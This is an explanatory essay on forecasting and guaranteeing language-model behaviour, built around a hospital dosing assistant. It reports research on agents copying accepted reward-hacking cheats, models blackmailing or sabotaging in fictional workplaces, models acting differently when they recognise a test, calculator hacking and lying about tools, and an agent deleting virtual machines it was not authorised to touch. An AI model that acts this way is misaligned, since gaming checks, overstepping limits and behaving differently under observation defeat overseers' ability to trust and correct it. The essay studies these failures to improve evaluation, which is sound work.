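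The software around a model can affect its behaviour as much as the language does. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold (the prompt, memory, tools and interface around the model), and C is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises them. Suppose two hospitals use the same model. One passes a nurse's question about a drug interaction straight to it, while the other has software that makes the model ask about current medicines and allergies first. Testing the weights alone could not reveal this difference, because both hospitals use the same weights.

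Vishwarupe and colleagues then tried four scaffolds on three models and collected 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which scaffold was used scored, from 0 to 2, how well each response helped the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. A scaffold with an explicit request for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with every scaffold, and Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot. With only about 15 transcripts per combination, the study could have missed small effects, but Claude's change was very large. If the hospital changed supplier, it could not assume that a safeguard that worked with the old model would work with the new one.

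### When the usual safe action becomes harmful

Sometimes one new fact changes which action is safe. Referring every difficult dosing question to a pharmacist is careful, unless the pharmacist is unreachable and the patient is getting worse. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models two versions of 351 multiple-choice dilemmas. The second version added an update that made the originally correct option harmful. For example, leaving a computer process running may be sensible until the model learns from the update that it is encrypting a server's files.

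On average, models that had chosen correctly at first kept the same answer after the update 32% of the time, compared with 15% on pairs of ordinary commonsense questions. The contrast was sharpest in 125 dilemmas about limited resources, where every model got more than 90% of the original versions right. Llama 3.1 8B got 120 right and Qwen3 32B got 117, so a hospital that looked only at these scores would have slightly preferred Llama. After the update, however, Llama kept its old answer in 108 of the 120 cases it had got right, while Qwen did so in 16 of its 117.

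Choi and Kwon asked three of the models to predict the result of the old action. In the 320 cases where these models had stuck with that action, they correctly predicted the harm 271 times.

Some of this tendency to keep the old answer may be reasonable caution about the update. In a repeat with seven models, describing the update as unverified raised the rate of doing so from 25% to 44%, and from 17% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that ignores unverified claims is harder to trick, so the same tendency could count as a fault in this test and a strength in a test of resistance to manipulation.

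### What other agents have done

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, often in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on whether agents copy one another's cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat by making its program return the wrong answer for that test.

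Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases, so testing one agent on its own would not have revealed how often agents would cheat after a teammate's cheat was accepted.

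Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked well unless the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. Only 20% of warned agents cheated without that label, compared with 82% with it.

Vaid also tested whether the effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the influence seems to have come from the conversation itself. Cheating also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, it rose from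 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, but this behaviour may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, and suggests that how the models rank may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so they don't show what Claude or GPT models would do in a different kind of task, such as one involving a shared record of hospital prescriptions.

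### What a general factor can and cannot predict

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best evidence that it is still useful to call a model honest or cautious, even though behaviour changes this much with context. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as flattery, deception and acceptance of correction, using 904 scenarios. Many scenarios put pressure on the model over several turns, for instance with a user who claims expertise to defend a bad business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5.

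Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.54 across all pairs of behaviours. Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis to find the general factor, the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for 60% of the variation, and the next component accounted for 8%. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people's scores on different mental tests.

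The 60% is an average over behaviours that differ greatly. Squaring a behaviour's correlation with the factor gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for.

| Behaviour | Correlation with the factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.232 | 5% |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

A model's general score would therefore be a good predictor of whether it deceives people strategically, but almost no help in predicting self-preservation. Petrova and Burden think the negative correlation between the general score and self-preservation may reflect a conflict between pursuing a goal and accepting shutdown. With only 24 models, though, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

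The factor describes how models compare with one another, which can stay the same while their behaviour changes. If every model scored one point lower with real users than in the test, the correlations, the factor and the ranking would not change, but every forecast based on the test scores would be one point too high. The averages also hide weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score and averaged 4.88 on safety, but only 4.03 on robustness to attacks such as attempts to persuade it to break its rules.

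It is also unclear what causes the factor. It correlates at 0.72 with a measure of general capability, so the two share about half their variation. Developers who train a model to avoid one kind of misconduct probably train it to avoid others, which would produce a general factor even if the behaviours had nothing in common inside the model. Petrova and Burden suggest the factor might predict behaviours nobody has tested. A good check would be to leave some behaviours out, predict them from the rest, and repeat this with scenarios in other languages and software.

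### Training that reaches distant situations

Training experiments give better evidence about causes, because researchers decide what to change. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models at Anthropic. They placed each model in a fictional workplace where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples.

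| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same method with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

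In the advice examples, a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, while in the tests the AI has to act. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit for a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the tests lowered the test scores for misconduct but did not reduce misconduct on the separate audits.

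Released models showed the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas similar to the test scenarios, almost never chose blackmail. But it misbehaved much more often in situations unlike those dilemmas than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such dilemmas.

The reasons in the examples seem to matter more than their format. Claude drafted the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, misconduct in the tests was 19%, almost as high as with no further training. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

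Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why these methods work, and they tested them mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models. Their results still suggest that a better score on the hospital's dosing test is more likely to reflect a broad change in the assistant's behaviour if the developer trained it on something quite different from the test. If the training used questions like those in the test, a better score may mean only that the assistant has learned to handle such questions.

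### When the test is itself a context

A pharmacist can check 100 tablets from a batch and draw conclusions about the rest, because being picked for testing does not change a tablet. People sometimes behave differently when they know that researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect), and so can language models. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, therefore undermines the usual inference from a sample to the population.

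Suppose the assistant gives an unsafe dose once in 1,000 answers when it recognises a test and once in 100 when it doesn't. It recognises 80% of the hospital's test questions as tests and mistakes 5% of real questions for tests. The two rates are then:

- in the test: 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 1% = 0.28%
- on the wards: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.955%

The real rate is more than three times the measured one. More test questions would only make the estimate of 0.28% more precise. To measure the real rate, the hospital would need questions that the assistant cannot distinguish from real ones, such as past conversations replayed through it.

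Models carry information that could help them recognise a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, though it may have partly picked up differences in subject and style. But a strict judge found no mention of being tested in at least 94% of each model's responses, and the classifier's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would mention a test.

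Reading a model's reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" is therefore a poor safeguard. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a certain notation more often in test-like contexts. When they removed every detected remark about testing from one model's reasoning, its use of the notation still differed by 7 percentage points between test-like and ordinary contexts. In a second model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

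Researchers still disagree about how much ordinary models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which stated awareness of being tested had little effect on open reasoning models, and others in which it increased refusals or reduced covert misconduct. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that the effect on safety behaviour is significant and differs between models.

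One way to test whether awareness of being evaluated improves a model's behaviour is to suppress that awareness inside the network. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. We would expect this result if awareness had been improving its behaviour, but the same features might also affect behaviour directly.

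Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that some of the same units in the open model QwQ-32B affect both its remarks about being tested and its refusals. They identified 5,000 units that were unusually active or inactive when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their usual values. Remarks about testing almost vanished. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, even when the response would not have contained such a remark. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the units' direct contribution to refusing. A drop in good behaviour after researchers suppress awareness is therefore weak evidence that the model had been behaving well because it recognised a test.

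### What a claim about a disposition must specify

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, defines a model's disposition as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. A claim about a disposition has to name the conditions under which the behaviour should appear. Calling a glass fragile, for example, means that it will break under certain conditions, such as being dropped on a hard floor. "The assistant is cautious about doses" names no conditions, so no result could clearly refute it.

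A model's behaviour can depend on settings that are easy to overlook, such as whether it reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A hospital that tested such an assistant with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, would be using it in a configuration it had not tested.

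A testable claim should therefore state:

- the model version, its settings, and the instructions, tools and other agents' work available to it
- the behaviour, and who or what decides whether it occurred
- the range of contexts, and how often each one arises in use
- the rate expected in each context, and what result would count against it

For the hospital, such a claim might be: "With reasoning on and access to the drug database, this version recommends a dose that two pharmacists judge unsafe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to nurses' questions about adults, in English or Polish, whether or not the prompt mentions a test." The two languages and two kinds of prompt make four contexts. To support the claim at the usual 95% level, the hospital would need about 3,000 answers without an unsafe dose in each context, or 12,000 in all. If the true rate in one context were 1 in 1,000, the chance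 of no unsafe answers in 3,000 would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The hospital would have no evidence about children from these tests.

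## Can tests before release forecast how often a model will misbehave?

The figure of 3,000 clean answers per context comes from a rule that doctors have used for decades. If an assistant gives unsafe doses at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons were reporting series of operations without complications.

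After 10,000 trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true rate could also be zero, but we can't tell from the trials whether it is.

### How much a clean test is worth

A test with no failures is good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests. If a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of such prompts, a test with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same result raises the odds by less than 3%. Raising them tenfold would take about 46,000 prompts without a failure.

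These figures are valid only if the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the hospital words each of 400 questions in 25 ways and the correlation is 0.1, its 10,000 trials are equivalent to only about 2,900 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 30,000 failures in 100 million uses to roughly 100,000.

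Developers' reports don't always allow this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at one task are not independent trials of a model's behaviour in general. A developer may also have rounded a few failures down to a reported rate of 0%, and readers can't calculate a limit from that rate without the number of trials.

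The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other failures to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. A hospital would have to decide whether a correct dose without a necessary warning counts as a failure.

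The most important assumption is that real use resembles the test. A model that gives only safe doses when tested on questions about adults, for instance, could still often give unsafe doses for children. Kaur compared two popular test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The test prompts may still resemble the messages of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those messages to check against.

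### Replaying old conversations

One way to make a test resemble use is to build it from past use. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its version deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to each message and discard the rest.
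2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each listed behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

If 36 of 200,000 regenerated replies contain harassment, for example, the forecast is 18 per 100,000.

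Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. On 6 March, before the release of GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 behaviours, ranging from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The tests on earlier models were retrospective.

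These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the real rate were 15 per 100,000, about half the forecasts would fall between 10 and 22.5. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

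Williams and colleagues also tested how well the simulation could predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with a set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases from three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures with any of the models and so could not show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

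A much simpler method, assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model, did about as well overall. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues stress that it came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the simple method's error equals the size of the change, so selecting the largest changes selects the cases where that method does worst.

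A developer can't pick out those cases before release, when it has only the forecasts. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In three of those eight (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the real rate moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its contribution the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, a mismatch they have since corrected. If they are right, forecasts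 for later models should be noticeably better.

### Finding behaviour nobody had listed

In calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later found this behaviour by running their automatic search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have discovered it this way before release. This is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when the test was run.

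The same search found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Even if the search would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, as Williams and colleagues assume, this result rules out only behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000.

### Whether the replay looks like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so Williams and colleagues checked how much the replayed conversations seemed like tests. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour and used other monitors to search its reasoning.

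| | Real conversations | Simulated | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |

The traditional tests included coding tasks and mathematics problems, which are easy to recognise from their format. The simulated conversations did much better, but this was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model would be continuing an older model's conversations, and might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

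### Agents and their tools

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. If an agent deleted a file last month, the new model won't find it, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside OpenAI. The simulating model could consult the original record, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up responses to similar commands, and read network services without changing them.

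To measure realism, they took real tasks that GPT-5.4 had carried out and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each with simulated tools. They then showed GPT-5.4 both versions and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks this way, it also misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. But matching the known rates of an existing model is easier than forecasting those of a new one.

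OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a failure that such a simulation revealed. A user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working copies of code.

### Forecasts without private data

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

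Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which the graders use to detect some kinds of deception. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI also warns that people who volunteer their conversations may leave out sensitive uses. A hospital with its own records is in a better position than most auditors because it could run last month's questions from nurses through each new version of its assistant.

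### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting failures in a test discards information about how risky each query is. Two queries may both get safe answers even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unsafe answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each query in a test, then uses the highest estimates to forecast the chance for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

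The method first converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries. It assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The top query among n has a share of about 1/n at or above it, so we can put 1/n into the formula and solve for its score. (The paper prints the solution with the sign of b reversed.)

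ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, then to about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore have about a 1 in 60 chance of a bad answer, although no query in the test had a chance above 1 in 10,000.

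Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives the straight line some support. For many distributions, the largest of many random values follows one of three patterns, including the Gumbel distribution, which gives this line. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with language-model training that the Gumbel distribution applies here, but they don't prove it.

They tested the method on Claude models with 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of its other forecasts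 must have been very far off. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence containing the dangerous information. This takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. They forecast whether more than half of the answers to the riskiest query would contain the keyword, and were right 75% of the time.

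Harm can also become likely even when no single query is especially risky. If the queries have risks p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million queries that each have a one in a million risk, the chance is about 63%.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Jones and colleagues need to know each query's risk, and measuring a small risk by repeated sampling is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show why a few samples are not enough. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

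Importance sampling is a faster method. Researchers make a copy of the model, alter its activations so that harmful answers are more likely, and sample answers from it. They correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it once in five. Five hundred samples from the original would probably contain no such answer. Five hundred from the copy would contain about 100, each weighted by the ratio of the two rates, 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 samples gives 0.0001, the original's rate. In practice, harmful answers vary and each has its own weight. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

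They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. The risk for one exact wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the topic as a whole.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original question would have had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk on unfamiliar topics would be harder. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models answering single questions.

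### Where the forecasts are weakest

**New users and uses.** Past conversations can't include uses that begin later. Suppose the assistant gives an unsafe dose once in 100,000 answers about adults and once in 1,000 answers about children. If the hospital opens it to the children's ward and 5% of questions are now about children, the overall rate rises about sixfold, even though the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Their data also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and access through other companies' software, so a hospital could not assume that OpenAI's forecasts apply to its own assistant. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in use.

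In long tasks, a small risk at each step can add up. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each of 200 steps, and the steps are independent, about 2% of its tasks will include at least one. Real steps are not independent, since an early mistake or a teammate's cheat, once accepted, can change everything that follows. A new kind of misbehaviour may appear when the new model takes a very different route from the old one. The simulated tools are also least reliable then, because the original record contains little information about what should happen next.

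OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Grading errors also matter more as failures get rarer. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be false alarms.

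Extrapolation can forecast lower rates, but only if the riskiest test queries resemble the queries that will trigger misbehaviour after release. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase, and no test query contains that phrase, the ten highest scores will not reflect the risk. Estimating the rate from the network's structure, without sampling, might avoid this problem, but nobody has made that work for a large language model.

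A model might act badly only when its actions have real consequences. Replayed conversations make it harder for the model to tell from the text whether the consequences are real. The averages for real and simulated conversations were similar, but that doesn't rule out this behaviour, because the model would need to spot the difference only in the few cases that matter. A more capable model might also notice flaws in the simulated tools that GPT-5.4 missed.

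More tests would not help with such a model. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant behaves perfectly when nothing real is at stake and dangerously otherwise. Such an assistant would pass every test, so no number of passes could lower the 10%. They would raise it slightly, by ruling out assistants that behave badly everywhere. Grading real conversations after release could reveal the misbehaviour if the graders recognise it, but by then some patients may already have received the wrong dose.

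## What can be guaranteed about a model's behaviour?

A hospital could test its AI assistant a million times and still miss behaviour that appears only when the consequences are real, whereas a proof that covered every possible question would rule that behaviour out. A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that must hold whenever its stated assumptions hold, so its value depends on the assumptions as much as on the statement. Some guarantees assume only that future questions will resemble past ones, and the hospital can have one of these for a model of any size. Others hold for every input in a region, however rare, but researchers have so far proved them only for networks much smaller than today's language models.

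### A guarantee from 99 past cases

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a list that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose the assistant chooses between four doses and gives each one a probability, and the hospital accepts a 10% error rate. The procedure described by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, would then work like this:

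1. Collect 99 past questions that played no part in training, and have pharmacists record the right dose for each.
2. Score each question as one minus the probability the assistant gave to the right dose, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With n cases and an error rate of α, it is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
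4. For a new question, list every dose whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list includes every dose with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the assistant gives 0.60 to 500 mg, 0.25 to 1,000 mg, 0.10 to 250 mg and 0.05 to 750 mg. The list is then 500 mg and 1,000 mg. The guarantee, leaving aside ties between scores, is

1 − α ≤ P(the right answer is on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

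which here means between 90% and 91%.

This works because, if the new question and the 99 old ones all come from the same source, the new question's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them. The right dose is on the list exactly when that score is in the first 90 places, which has a 90% chance of happening.

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the assistant's scores are random noise, but the lists are then long and useless. Lower error rates require more cases. With 99 cases and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the cut-off would be the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every list would have to include all four doses. The hospital would need at least 999 cases before a list could leave out any dose.

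The 90% is also an average over patients. Suppose a tenth of the questions are about children, and the right dose is on the list for 95% of adults but only 45% of children. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though most of the children's lists omit the right dose. The hospital could repeat the procedure using only children's cases, but it would have to think of every such group itself. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the rate for each kind of input without assuming something about the data.

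Suppose the hospital then opens a children's ward, and half of the questions are about children. With the same model and the same cut-off, the right dose is now on the list only 70% of the time. The guarantee no longer applies, so this result doesn't refute it. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) states the guarantee for the case in which the calibration data and the new data have the same distribution. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee, of 1 − α − η, for some data that break the usual assumption, but this is useful only if η is small. The hospital would also lose the guarantee if it took its 99 cases from a test that the assistant recognised as a test.

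### Proofs over a region of inputs

In formal verification of a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region, however rare.

Suppose one part of a small network computes a dose of 15 mg per kilogram and another computes a limit of 16 mg per kilogram. We want to prove that the dose stays below the limit for every body weight from 50 to 60 kg. This is obvious to us, but a program checking it has only the network's weights and units to work with. The simplest method calculates the range of each quantity separately, which gives 750 to 900 mg for the dose and 800 to 960 mg for the limit. These ranges overlap, so the method can't prove this, because it doesn't take into account that the dose and the limit rise together.

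One remedy is to split the region into smaller ranges. From 50 to 52 kg, the dose is at most 780 mg and the limit is at least 800 mg, so the dose stays below the limit. The same check works for the remaining four ranges of 2 kg. Another remedy is to bound each quantity by a straight line in the patient's weight instead of by two fixed numbers, which accounts for how the two quantities change together. The best current programs combine both methods. The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs, since cutting each of 30 inputs in half produces about a billion pieces.

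*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported that verification methods had handled networks with up to a million units, and that most of the work concerned small changes to images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent annual competition, whose main track had 3,373 tasks on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. The winning program settled 3,164 of the tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Only 18 tasks involved the largest network, an image classifier, so the overall success rate is little guide to how well the program handles that network.

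The properties are mostly about numbers. In one set of tasks, networks with 13,000 parameters receive five numbers about the position and movement of aircraft and advise a pilot which way to turn. Other tasks involve checking whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether predicted power flows stay within a transmission line's limits. Many of the rest involve checking whether an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel may change slightly.

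Training an image classifier to make proofs easier lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues trained one such network on small photographs in ten categories. It classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove for 66.0% of the photographs that the answer stays correct if each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A change of 8 steps is still hard to see, and a photograph taken from another angle would be far outside the range covered by the proof.

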